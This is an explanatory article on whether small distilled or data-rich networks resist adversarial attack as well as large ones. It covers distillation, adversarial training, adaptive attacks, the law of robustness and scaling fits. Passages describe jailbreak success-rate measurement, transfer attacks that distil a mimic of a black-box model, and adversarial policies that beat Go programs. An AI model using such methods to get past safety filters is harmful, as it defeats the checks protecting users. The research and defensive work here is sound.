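# Whether small distilled models trained on more data can outperform large networks in adversarial settings

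## What is being compared, and what makes a setting adversarial

A neural network computes its answers using many numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts to fit examples. Networks with more parameters usually do better on ordinary tests but need more computation to run, so developers look for ways to get similar performance from smaller ones. Some train the small network on far more data than is usual for its size. Others use distillation, which trains the small network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). Both methods often work on ordinary tests, but it is much less clear that they work when an opponent is trying to make the network fail.

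In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) distilled an 8-billion-parameter safety filter, which flags harmful messages to and from a chatbot, into one with 435 million parameters. The small filter scored slightly higher on average across four public test sets. Those test sets were fixed collections of messages, so the scores don't measure how well the small filter would do against someone who spends a week looking for a message that gets past it.

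Some researchers hold that a network must be large to resist attack. Others think that more data and distillation can substitute for size, and still others think that neither approach helps much against an opponent who studies the system. Part of this disagreement is about the facts, but a good part of it arises because researchers measure different things and call them by the same name.

### Size, data and compute

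Size here means the number of parameters. Researchers count training data in images or, for language models, in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train, run or attack a model.

For language models, a simple rule relates the three. Running a network with N parameters on one token takes about 2N operations, and training on a token takes about three times as many, so training on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. Training a 1-billion-parameter network on 20 billion tokens therefore takes roughly 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, warn that the rule is too rough for small models that read long inputs, but it is good enough for comparing orders of magnitude.

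Training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best language model for a fixed amount of training compute. Developers train many small models on far more than that, a practice called overtraining. Overtraining a small model takes more compute than training a larger model to the same quality. But the small model takes less compute each time it is used, and running a heavily used model typically takes more compute in total than training it.

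### What distillation adds to a bare label

In ordinary training, each example has one correct answer, called a hard label, such as "car" for a picture of a car. A trained network assigns a probability to every possible answer, and Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) argued in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* that the probabilities of the wrong answers are useful. For example, a good network gives a picture of a BMW a very small chance of being a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being a carrot. A soft label is the full set of a teacher network's probabilities, used as a training target.

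The student's training then minimises a weighted sum of two errors. In the form that Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues (2024), in *Model Mimic Attack*, give as standard, it is roughly:

loss = α · (error on the true label) + (1 − α) · T² · (divergence from the teacher)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. The error on the true label is −ln q, where q is the probability the student gives to the correct answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence adds up p · ln(p/q) over all the answers, where p is the teacher's probability for each answer and q is the student's, and it is zero when the two agree exactly. A confident teacher puts nearly all its probability on one answer, which leaves little to learn from the rest. For the divergence term, both networks therefore divide their raw scores by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities, and a higher T spreads the probabilities out. The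 factor T² keeps the two terms in proportion when T changes.

An invented example shows what the extra term does. Suppose the teacher's raw scores for a picture of a car are 6 for "car", 2 for "truck" and −2 for "carrot". At a temperature of 1 these become probabilities of 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003. At a temperature of 4 they become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose also that student A has learned the teacher's scores exactly, while student B has swapped the scores for "truck" and "carrot".

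| Invented example | Car (T = 4) | Truck (T = 4) | Carrot (T = 4) | Error on the true label (T = 1) | Divergence from the teacher (T = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | | |
| Student A | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.018 | 0 |
| Student B | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.018 | 0.155 |

The two students have the same loss on the true label, so ordinary training doesn't favor A. Their losses on the soft label differ, and after multiplication by T² = 16 the gap is about 2.5, much larger than the loss on the true label. Training on the soft label therefore pushes student B to treat cars as more similar to trucks than to carrots.

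Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft labels, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After a single correction for how rarely it guessed "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, although it had learned about 3s only from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" on images of other digits. The experiment included no adversarial attacks, so it shows that distillation can pass on ordinary accuracy, but not whether it also passes on resistance to attack.

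### Adversarial training and how to score an attack

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. Any claim that a model resists such inputs needs a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) breaks down into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the network, including its weights, while one with black-box access can at most send inputs and see the outputs.

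The usual defence is adversarial training, which means training on attacked inputs with the correct answers attached. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one formula:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and L the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answer is. S is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner part (max) is the attack, which finds, for each training example, the permitted change δ that makes the network most wrong. The outer part (min) is the defence, which adjusts the parameters so that the network does as well as possible on those worst cases.

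At each step of the inner search, the attack changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then brings the image back within the permitted range if necessary. For small colour images the common limit is 8/255, so no pixel value may change by more than 8 levels out of 255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that taking ten such steps per image multiplies the computation for each round of training by about nine. The training protects only against changes in S, so a network that withstands faint pixel noise may still fail on a rotated picture.

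Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a specified attack. The two can differ widely. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, Bartoldson and colleagues reported that the best clean accuracy was about 100% and reached a record robust accuracy of 74%.

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, since a better attack might have found more failures. Random testing is no substitute for an attack. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails on one in a billion inputs. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker searches for one deliberately.

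With language models the usual measure is attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack makes the model fail. In a jailbreak, the model fails by giving help it was trained to refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that published rates are actually shares of harmful requests, not of attempts, and that many studies count a request as broken if any one of many tries succeeds. A request that works one time in a hundred has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Huang and colleagues drew 392 responses per request for their own attack and compared the result with a rival attack that got only one.

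Another program usually decides whether an attack succeeded, and its mistakes can also distort the comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each comply half the time and the program judges 80% of each model's answers correctly. The measured success rates are still 46% and 60%, because the program makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models. Small and large language models write rather differently, so a ten-point gap between their measured rates may come partly from the judging program's mistakes.

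Most of the argument depends on what counts as an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 paper on broken defences, defines it as an attack built after the defence is completely specified, using everything known about the defence and limited only by the threat model. Carlini and colleagues think tests without an adaptive attack are of very limited use, because existing attacks were tuned to existing defences and may fail against a new one for accidental reasons. Tests that attempt adaptive attacks can still miss weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose evaluations had attempted such attacks.

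This matters especially when comparing models of different sizes. If a researcher builds an attack on a large model, replays it on a small one, and finds that the small model holds up better, the most likely explanation is that the attack wasn't designed for the small model.

### Three settings that share the word "adversarial"

In the setting described so far, an attacker targets the model by altering its input, for example by adding faint noise to a photograph, writing a jailbreak, or rewording a spam message to get past a filter. The measure is how often the model fails.

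Games are different because every opponent is an adversary in some sense. An opponent who simply plays to win tests a system's general strength, while one who hunts for that system's weaknesses tests how hard it is to exploit. A very strong system can still be easy to exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program trained against KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The attacker wins even when KataGo looks ahead with up to ten million search steps, called visits, before each move. One of the paper's authors learned to carry out the attack by hand and beat several superhuman programs with it. So when a small network beats a large one head to head, the result shows that it is the stronger player but very little about whether it is harder to exploit. Adaptive attacks exist in games too. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained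 attacker won 65% of its games against a later version of KataGo that had undergone defensive training.

In the remaining setting, the contest is between people who use models as tools. Attackers use them to find software flaws or write jailbreaks, and defenders use them to search for the same flaws first. Attackers can also use distillation itself. Lukyanov and colleagues query a network whose internals they cannot see, train a student to mimic it, attack the student with full access, and then use the resulting inputs against the original. For defense, Lee and colleagues used their small filter to score prompts during automated red teaming (deliberate attacks on one's own system to find its faults), which cut a run from over 17 hours to about 9. In such work, a tool's own resistance to attack may matter little compared with how much useful searching it does for the money, where a small model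 starts with an obvious advantage.

### Four ways to compare a small network with a large one

A claim that one network outperforms another needs a basis of comparison. At least four are reasonable: equal training data, equal training compute, equal running cost, and the best result regardless of resources. The table uses invented numbers to compare the robust accuracy of two hypothetical message filters, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 10 billion.

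| Basis of comparison | Set-up | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal training data | 200 billion tokens each | 50% | 62% |
| Equal training compute | Small: 2 trillion tokens; large: 200 billion | 64% | 62% |
| Equal cost of use | 2 trillion tokens each; small checks ten reworded copies of a message and takes a vote, large checks one | 71% | 69% |
| Best at any cost | No limit on data, training or checking | 74% | 80% |

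The large filter wins on the first and last rows and the small one wins on the middle two, and these results are consistent. Someone putting a filter on a phone should care about how much compute it takes to run. Someone guarding a system where one failure is a catastrophe should probably care about the last row. Most headline claims for small models come from the middle two rows. In a real comparison at equal training compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a model a third the size of the previous record holder and improved on its robust accuracy by one percentage point.

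Distillation complicates the comparison because training the teacher also takes compute. Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They found that if a teacher already exists or will serve many students, distillation beats ordinary training for a student of the same size, up to a compute budget that grows with the student's size. With enough data or compute, ordinary training always catches up. Ordinary training is also the better use of compute if the teacher has to be trained for a single student. They measured how well the models predict ordinary text, so these thresholds may well be different for performance under attack.

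The attacker's compute is also limited. Each step of an attack that uses the network's internals takes compute roughly in proportion to the network's size, so with the same compute, an attacker can run only about a tenth as many steps against a network with ten times the parameters. If a study allows the same number of steps against both networks, the attacker of the larger one therefore gets more compute.

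### Distillation is one thing, more data another

Claims that "small distilled models trained on more data" hold up well combine two changes, distillation and more data, and many studies test only one. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their image classifiers on up to 300 million synthetic pictures produced by another model. This tests the effect of data but not distillation, because the classifiers never had to match a teacher's probabilities. The digit experiment of Hinton and colleagues comes close to testing distillation alone, since it kept the same student and training images and added only soft labels. The 435-million-parameter filter had both a teacher and a large batch of synthetic messages.

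Isolating the effect of distillation under attack requires training two students of the same size on the same inputs, one with true labels and one with a teacher's outputs, and then running a new adaptive attack against each. Comparing them with a third student, trained with true labels on more data, would show whether the teacher was worth using instead of the extra data.

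## The view that resisting attack requires large networks

The argument for large networks starts from the observation that small ones often fail at adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues took a tiny network for recognising handwritten digits and kept doubling its size. Even a small network could learn to read the digits with ordinary training, but when it was trained against a strong multi-step attack, it gave the same answer for every picture.

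Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, later estimated network sizes from the published curves. Robust accuracy stays near 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten digits, until the network has about 200,000 parameters. It then jumps to roughly 90% and rises slowly to about 95% at 3 million.

A year before Mądry and colleagues, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reported a similar pattern on the much larger ImageNet photographs. Its experiments varied one network from half to twice its normal size and trained each version both with and without attacked inputs. With attacked inputs, known as adversarial training, robustness to a one-step attack rose steadily with size, as did robustness to multi-step attacks, with some exceptions. Without adversarial training, robustness peaked at an intermediate size.

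### Why the boundary has to be more complicated

A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each answer. Ordinary training requires only that each example fall in the right region, while adversarial training requires the same of every permitted alteration of that example, so the boundary must stay outside the small box of alterations around it.

A made-up example in two dimensions shows how resisting attack can require a more complicated boundary. Two blue points are at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and a red point is between them at (2, 0.5). The horizontal line at height 0.25 separates the colours. If an attacker can move any point by up to 0.3 along each axis, the blue points can rise to height 0.3 and the red point can drop to 0.2, so neither that line nor any other straight line is sure to separate them. The boxes of possible positions around the points don't overlap,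 so a perfect boundary still exists, but it has to pass over the first blue point, dip under the red one and rise again over the second blue point.

Mądry and colleagues suggested that their results arise because a robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary between classes, which takes more parameters to describe. Similarly, a straight line takes two numbers to describe, and a bent one takes more. An image classifier has to fit its boundary to tens of thousands of training images in thousands of dimensions. Their paper illustrates this explanation with a sketch but doesn't prove it, and the sketch doesn't show how many more parameters a robust boundary needs.

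### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke supplied a number. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest rate at which a network's output changes as its input moves. If the constant is L, moving the input a distance r changes the output by at most L × r, so a network with a small constant is hard to fool with small changes. Their theorem covers a network f with p parameters and n training examples, each made of d numbers. If the network fits the training labels to below the noise level, then with high probability

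Lip(f) ≥ roughly (ε/σ) · √(nd/p)

Here σ² is the noise level, the part of the variation in the labels that the inputs don't determine. If annotators split evenly on whether a smudged digit is a 4 or a 9, for example, the recorded label is partly chance. The gap ε is how far the network's average squared error on the training set falls below σ². A network can only get below σ² by memorising some of the noise. "Roughly" means up to constants and logarithmic factors.

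Besides independent training examples, the theorem makes three assumptions:

- The labels contain some noise, so σ² is above zero.
- A small change in the parameters makes only a limited change in the output, and no parameter is astronomically large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) defines isoperimetry as the condition that, for any bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L, the probability that f(x) lies at least t from its average is at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where d is the input dimension and c is a constant. When d is large, a smooth function therefore takes nearly the same value on nearly all inputs. High-dimensional Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on spheres have this property.

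In the proof sketch, the labels are coin flips, +1 or −1, and one smooth function is chosen before any data is seen. Because the function is almost constant across the inputs, it can't output +1 on a large share of them and −1 on another large share. The chance that it matches all n coin flips is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). With N functions to choose from, the chance that at least one matches is at most N times that.

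A network with p parameters can represent only a limited number of functions, N. If each parameter had a thousand distinguishable settings, N would be 1000^p, and its natural logarithm would be about 7p. A match is likely only if that logarithm is at least comparable to nd/L². Ignoring constants, p must therefore be at least nd/L², so L ≥ √(nd/p).

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, each made up of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so nd is about 154 million. The table gives √(nd/p) for three network sizes, leaving out ε/σ and the constant factors. The theorem assumes inputs are scaled so that two typical ones are roughly a distance of 1 apart, so a Lipschitz constant of around 1 or 2 is enough to separate labels of +1 and −1. With a Lipschitz constant of 10, the output somewhere swings from −1 to +1 over a fifth of that distance.

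| Parameters | √(nd/p), 50,000 images | √(nd/p), 500,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 10 | 32 |
| 15 million | 3.2 | 10 |
| 150 million | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Training a network of fixed size on ten times the data raises the bound by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, and bringing it back down takes ten times the parameters. On its face, this counts directly against training small networks on more data, because a small network can fit all the extra examples only by becoming steeper.

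Bubeck and Sellke also considered distillation and concluded that it does not get around the law. Their proof concerns networks in which most of the weights are zero. For these networks, the bound depends on the number of non-zero weights and only logarithmically on the size of the original network. A student made by removing weights from a much larger teacher therefore faces almost the same limit as any other network of the student's size.

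### What the law leaves open

The law is a lower bound on steepness. A network that fits the noise can't be smooth with fewer than about nd parameters, but it may still have many weaknesses with more. Bubeck and Sellke showed that a smooth solution exists at about n(d + 1) parameters by constructing a function that stores every training example and places a gentle bump around each one, but training isn't guaranteed to find anything like it. The Lipschitz constant also measures the steepest slope anywhere, and they note that a function can fit the data while being almost flat on average. The steep places might be rare, although a competent attacker will look for them.

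The condition about noise probably matters most for small networks trained on more data. The law applies only to a network that fits its training labels better than the noise allows. A small network with far more examples than parameters usually can't memorise much of the noise, so ε is small or negative and the bound weakens or disappears. The 3.2-fold penalty in the table assumes that ε stays the same as the data grows, which is hard to achieve with a network of fixed size. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level could avoid the need for a large network, and they cite experiments in which stopping early helped.

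Distillation may avoid the theorem in a similar way. A student that copies a teacher's 50–50 prediction for the smudged digit doesn't need to memorise which label the annotator chose. If the teacher has averaged out the noise, the student can match it closely without fitting the original labels to below the noise level, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The claim that distillation can't get round the law therefore holds for a student that fits the noise, and experiments are needed to find out whether real students do.

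It is also unclear which value of d to use. Real photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so their effective dimension is lower than the pixel count. For the handwritten digits, Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150. With 60,000 images, a robust network would then need 1 to 10 million parameters. The networks of Mądry and colleagues became robust at 200,000 to 3 million. The estimate is off by a factor of a few, but it is much closer than the classical rule of one parameter per example, which gives tens of thousands.

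For ImageNet, with 14 million images, Bubeck and Sellke guessed an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the pixel count and arrived at 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained ImageNet networks at the time had 100 million to 1 billion. They suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because nobody had trained one large enough. This reasoning is highly speculative, as they acknowledged. They also mention a published estimate that puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40, which would lower the requirement to about 560 million parameters, a size some of those networks had already reached. They warn that such estimates may be too low for their purposes, because tightly packed data behaves as if it had more dimensions.

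The theorem's constants also limit where it applies. For the theorem to hold with 99% probability, its formal version requires nε² to be at least about 67,000. Since ε is below 1, CIFAR-10's 50,000 images can't meet that requirement at any noise level. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026), which extends the law to networks with several outputs and to other kinds of data, restates the original version with a looser requirement of about 30,000. With 50,000 images, ε must still be at least 0.78, which for labels of +1 and −1 means that more than a quarter of the labels would have to be wrong. Requirements like these usually reflect how a proof works more than how networks behave, so the CIFAR-10 table is best read as showing how the bound scales. Mathematicians are still working on the conditions, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*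 (2026) takes up a case that Bubeck and Sellke left open.

### What happens when researchers vary the size

Experiments on size alone have disagreed for years. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) compared networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Two lightweight networks, with 1.5 and 30 megabytes of parameters, were about as vulnerable to attacks as one with 513 megabytes. Neither the largest nor the most accurate network tested was the most robust. But the networks also differed in design, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

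*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that its wider networks were better at resisting attacks that follow the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. But they were more vulnerable to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small successful change by a different kind of optimisation. The paper's explanation is that wider networks have smaller gradients, so gradient-following attacks can fail and make the networks look more robust than they are.

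If large networks seemed robust only because the attacks on them failed, much of the evidence for size would be misleading. Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*. They built ten versions of each network design, from too small to fit the training data to far larger than necessary, and attacked each version with full access to its weights. They checked the attacks with an automated package that detects known signs of failure, such as uninformative gradients or badly chosen settings. They also ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. The larger networks were still more robust, and the checks found no known fault in the attacks.

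This is fairly good evidence that size helps networks of one design. But those networks had no adversarial training, and without it the advantage may be of little use. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit network without adversarial training to 99.2% accuracy on clean images, and a single-step attack cut that to 6.4%. Their wide CIFAR-10 network did have adversarial training, and in this case a large network stayed about as robust when the attacker changed the loss, with 45.8% accuracy under their strongest gradient attack and 46.8% under one using the Carlini–Wagner loss.

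Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison of size and data in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They tested 36 existing image classifiers, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, on pictures altered in six broad ways. The alterations included random shifts in colour and brightness, geometric patterns laid over the image, manipulated objects, common corruptions such as blur, and artistic renderings. They measured the attack success rate only on pictures a network had classified correctly before the change.

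On average, the rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Those figures come from two separate fits, and larger networks tend to be trained on more data (the correlation was 0.59), so each fit attributes some of one factor's effect to the other. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the estimated effect of size shrank only slightly, but most of the estimated effect of data disappeared.

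| Change in attack success rate | Fitted separately | Fitted together |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training data | −3.2 points | −0.5 points |
| Ten times the parameters | −13.4 points | −12.5 points |

Taken literally, the joint fit means that a network a tenth of the size would need 27 successive tenfold increases in data to match the larger one's robustness. Nobody could supply that much data, and a straight-line fit isn't reliable when extended that far. But the fit does suggest that, among networks people have built, adding data has done little for robustness at a given size.

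The results for individual networks complicate this view. The most resistant of the 36 was DINOv2-G, which has 1.1 billion parameters, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and had an attack success rate of 10.3%. Two networks of about the same size came close to that rate but did not match it, despite training on roughly 155 times as many images from the web. Swinv2-L, with 198 million parameters and 14 million training images, had a rate of 16.8%, compared with the roughly 30% predicted from its size alone. A better design and training procedure can therefore reduce attack success as much as a tenfold increase in size.

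Training on the attack itself also made a large difference. An ordinary ResNet50, with 26 million parameters, did badly even when the geometric patterns were faint. After three further rounds of training in which half the pictures had such patterns, it was one of the two networks that came closest to human performance on them. The other was more than three times its size. But the small network's resistance did not carry over to patterns in unfamiliar colours, a weakness an attacker would quickly find.

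The image alterations in this study were mostly fixed in advance or random, and none used a network's gradients or responded to a particular network's weaknesses. Size clearly helps networks handle unusual images like these, but an adaptive attack is a different test, and Zimmerli and colleagues say that gradient-based attacks are needed to find out whether the trends hold. In work on adversarial training, where researchers do use such attacks, data has a much larger role in the fitted scaling laws.

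### An argument about whether scale is enough

In a talk called *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, AI safety researcher Adam Gleave noted that researchers have written about 10,000 papers on adversarial examples without solving the problem. Yet, he added, other problems that had remained unsolved after more than a decade of research were solved with enough compute and data.

In 2022, the computer scientist Boaz Barak and Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist and well-known advocate of scaling, argued over this in the comments under Barak and Edelman's essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. Barak thought it fair to say that adversarial robustness is much harder to achieve than ordinary performance, and that the difficulty doesn't simply go away with scale.

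Branwen replied that nobody knew that. There was little research on robustness at different scales, and what existed suggested that robustness improved with scale. KataGo, the Go program that lost to an adversarial attacker, was tiny by the standards of language models, with perhaps 10 million parameters. Branwen also cited the law of robustness as a reason to think that much larger networks would be enough and might be necessary. Given the long record of broken defences, Branwen thought that defending small networks might be impossible.

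Under the conditions about noise, the law supports the claim that large size is necessary, but a lower bound can't show that it is enough. The argument from broken defences is suggestive at best, because defences for small networks would keep failing whether only small networks were indefensible or all networks were. Barak similarly objected that the failure of defences for small models is no evidence that size alone will protect larger ones. Barak also thought it unfair to compare parameter counts between games and language, since a very strong game-playing network may need far fewer parameters than a language model.

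Barak's own evidence was a set of plots comparing many image classifiers on clean and altered pictures. On naturally occurring changes, such as photographs from a different source, models trained on more data did better than their clean accuracy would suggest. On adversarial changes, most of them did worse than that, and adversarial training helped far more than extra data. This is strong evidence against the hope that models will become robust without being trained for it, but weaker evidence about size, because the plots singled out models trained on more data. Barak assumed that, to a first approximation, a bigger model and more data have similar effects. In the law of robustness they have opposite effects, and in the joint fit of Zimmerli and colleagues a tenfold increase in size has about 27 times the effect of a tenfold increase in data.

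## The view that more training data can replace size

Extra training data had almost no effect on robustness in the joint fit of Zimmerli and colleagues. But none of the 36 networks in that fit had adversarial training (training on attacked images), and none faced an attack that used its gradients. In adversarially trained networks, extra data has been one of the main sources of progress, and it has helped a smaller network outperform a much larger one.

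There was a hint of this even among the 36 networks. Some shared a design from the CLIP family, which learns from captioned pictures, and these were almost always more robust when trained on more data.

### Why resisting attack takes more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) gave a theoretical reason in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They studied an artificial problem with two classes, in which each input is a list of d numbers. The average inputs of the two classes are negatives of each other, and every input is its class average plus random noise. If the noise isn't too large, one training example is enough to classify new inputs almost perfectly. If an attacker can shift every number by up to ε, the number of examples needed grows roughly as ε²√d, whatever the learning method.

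To see why, suppose each input has 10,000 numbers. Each number averages +1 or −1 in the first class and the opposite in the second, with noise that has a standard deviation of 5. The classifier flips the signs of the second-class training examples, then averages all the examples into a template. It multiplies each number in a new input by the matching template entry and adds the products. If the total is positive, it assigns the input to the first class. First-class inputs have an average total of about 10,000. An attacker who can shift each number by 0.5 lowers that total by the amounts below.

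| Training examples | Random spread of the total | Reduction by the attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,600 | 20,300 | about 100% | about 0% |
| 5 | 1,200 | 9,800 | about 100% | about 56% |
| 10 | 950 | 7,500 | about 100% | over 99% |

A template made from one example is mostly noise. This does little harm on ordinary inputs, because the noise in the input is unrelated to the noise in the template and their products largely cancel. An attacker who knows the template can push all 10,000 numbers in the input the wrong way at once, so the small errors add up. Averaging over more examples removes noise from the template, which leaves less for the attacker to exploit. The classifier has 10,000 weights in every row of the table, so the improvement comes entirely from the additional data.

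The law of robustness applies to networks that memorise the noise in their labels. For those networks, more data makes robustness harder to achieve at a fixed size. The law doesn't rule out the benefit of extra data here, which comes from averaging noise away.

How much extra data a robust classifier needs depends on the problem. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs in which each number takes one of two values. Linear classifiers again needed many more examples to resist attack, but rounding each number to the nearer value before classifying removed the need for extra data. The theory therefore shows that robust learning can need far more data, but only experiments can show whether it does for photographs.

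### Where the extra images came from

Labelled photographs are expensive, so Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trained an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 labelled photographs of CIFAR-10 and used it to label another 500,000 pictures from the web. They then ran adversarial training on both sets together. Their 36-million-parameter network scores 59.5% on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests image classifiers with AutoAttack. A slightly deeper network from the same year, trained without the extra pictures, scores 53.1%.

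In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained image generators on the CIFAR-10 training set alone and drew up to 100 million synthetic pictures from them, so they needed no new photographs. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a newer diffusion model, a generator that starts from random noise and cleans it up step by step until a picture appears. All three groups trained the same 36-million-parameter design, so their leaderboard scores are fairly easy to compare.

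| Images added to CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy, 36 million parameters |
|---|---|
| 500,000 from the web (Carmon and colleagues) | 59.5% |
| 100 million synthetic (Gowal and colleagues) | 63.4% |
| 20 million synthetic, newer generator (Wang and colleagues) | 67.3% |

Training methods also improved over those four years, so data doesn't explain all of the improvement. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) collects results that allow a closer comparison. Trained with the method of Wang and colleagues on 1 million synthetic images, the same design reached 63.4%. Training for twice as long on the same images raised this only to 64.0%. With 20 million images and six times the original training length, it reached 67.3%. Most of that gain therefore seems to come from the additional images.

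Synthetic images help even though the generator learned from the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier, probably because they reduce robust overfitting. When adversarial training repeatedly uses a fixed set of images, the training loss keeps falling but robust accuracy on new images eventually gets worse. A steady supply of new images makes memorising harder. Gowal and colleagues got a small improvement even from random images, so the images don't have to be realistic to help. Huang and colleagues suspect that image quality may matter less than researchers have assumed, and they mention evidence that synthetic images are easier to classify than real ones.

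With the same number of images, larger networks still did better. Gowal and colleagues trained three networks on 100 million synthetic images each. The one with about 11 million parameters reached 58.5%, the one with 36 million reached 63.4%, and the one with 267 million reached 66.1%. Two years later, Wang and colleagues got 67.3% from the 36-million-parameter design with a fifth as many images. Better data and training had outweighed a sevenfold difference in size, but nobody had yet worked out how much more data a smaller network needs to match a larger one.

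### A formula for trading size against data

Bartoldson and colleagues worked out how far data can replace size on CIFAR-10, with adversarial perturbations limited to the usual 8/255. They trained eight networks of the same general design, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generator settings of very different quality, four of which supplied 100 million images each and three 30 million each. In nearly all runs the network saw each image only once, so training on more images meant training on new ones.

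They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones. A perfect match scores 0, and the seven settings ranged from 1.65 to 35.54. The formula they fitted to the test loss, which combines errors on clean and attacked images, is

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term is the loss due to limited size, and the second is the loss due to limited data. The third is a floor that neither a larger network nor more data can lower. The fitted constants are A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. The other two depend on image quality, with B′ = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28) and E′ = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16. Worse images raise the floor, E′, so training on more of them cannot bring the loss as low as better images could.

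In these experiments, training takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, compared with 6ND for a language model. The multiplier is larger because each weight acts at many positions in an image and because attacking every training image adds much more work. A fixed budget therefore fixes the product of N and D, and the best split minimises the sum of the first two terms. Under that split, N grows as compute to the power β/(α + β), which is about 0.49, and D grows as compute to the power 0.51. With ten times the compute, the best choice is a network about three times as large, trained on slightly more than three times as many images.

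That near-equal split depends on good images, so more data can replace size only if the data is good. With the worst generator, a simpler fitting method gave exponents of 0.73 for size and 0.27 for data. Ten times the compute would then require a network more than five times as large and almost twice as many images.

The 267-million-parameter network of Wang and colleagues had held the record among standard networks of this design, with 70.69% accuracy under attack. According to the formula, it was too large for its training budget. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same training budget to train a 79-million-parameter network on more images, and it reached 71.59%. The smaller network also takes about 70% less computation to run, and its clean accuracy was almost the same, at 93.11% compared with 93.25%.

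The formula can be checked against both networks and the best one that Bartoldson and colleagues trained, which has 366 million parameters. The table uses the rounded constants and the quality of the best generator. The shared budget implies 350 million images for the small network.

| Parameters | Images seen | Size term | Data term | Floor | Predicted robust accuracy | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
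| 267 million | 100 million | 0.064 | 0.109 | 0.561 | 70.8% | 70.7% |
| 79 million | about 350 million | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.561 | 71.2% | 71.6% |
| 366 million | 500 million | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.561 | 73.6% | 73.7% |

The match is partly luck, because the predictions are for a slightly weaker attack that usually gives scores about a point higher than AutoAttack. All three networks were also trained on some real photographs, which the formula doesn't account for. But the formula's terms show that the large network lost more from its shortage of images than it gained from its size, and that the small one had a better balance of size and images.

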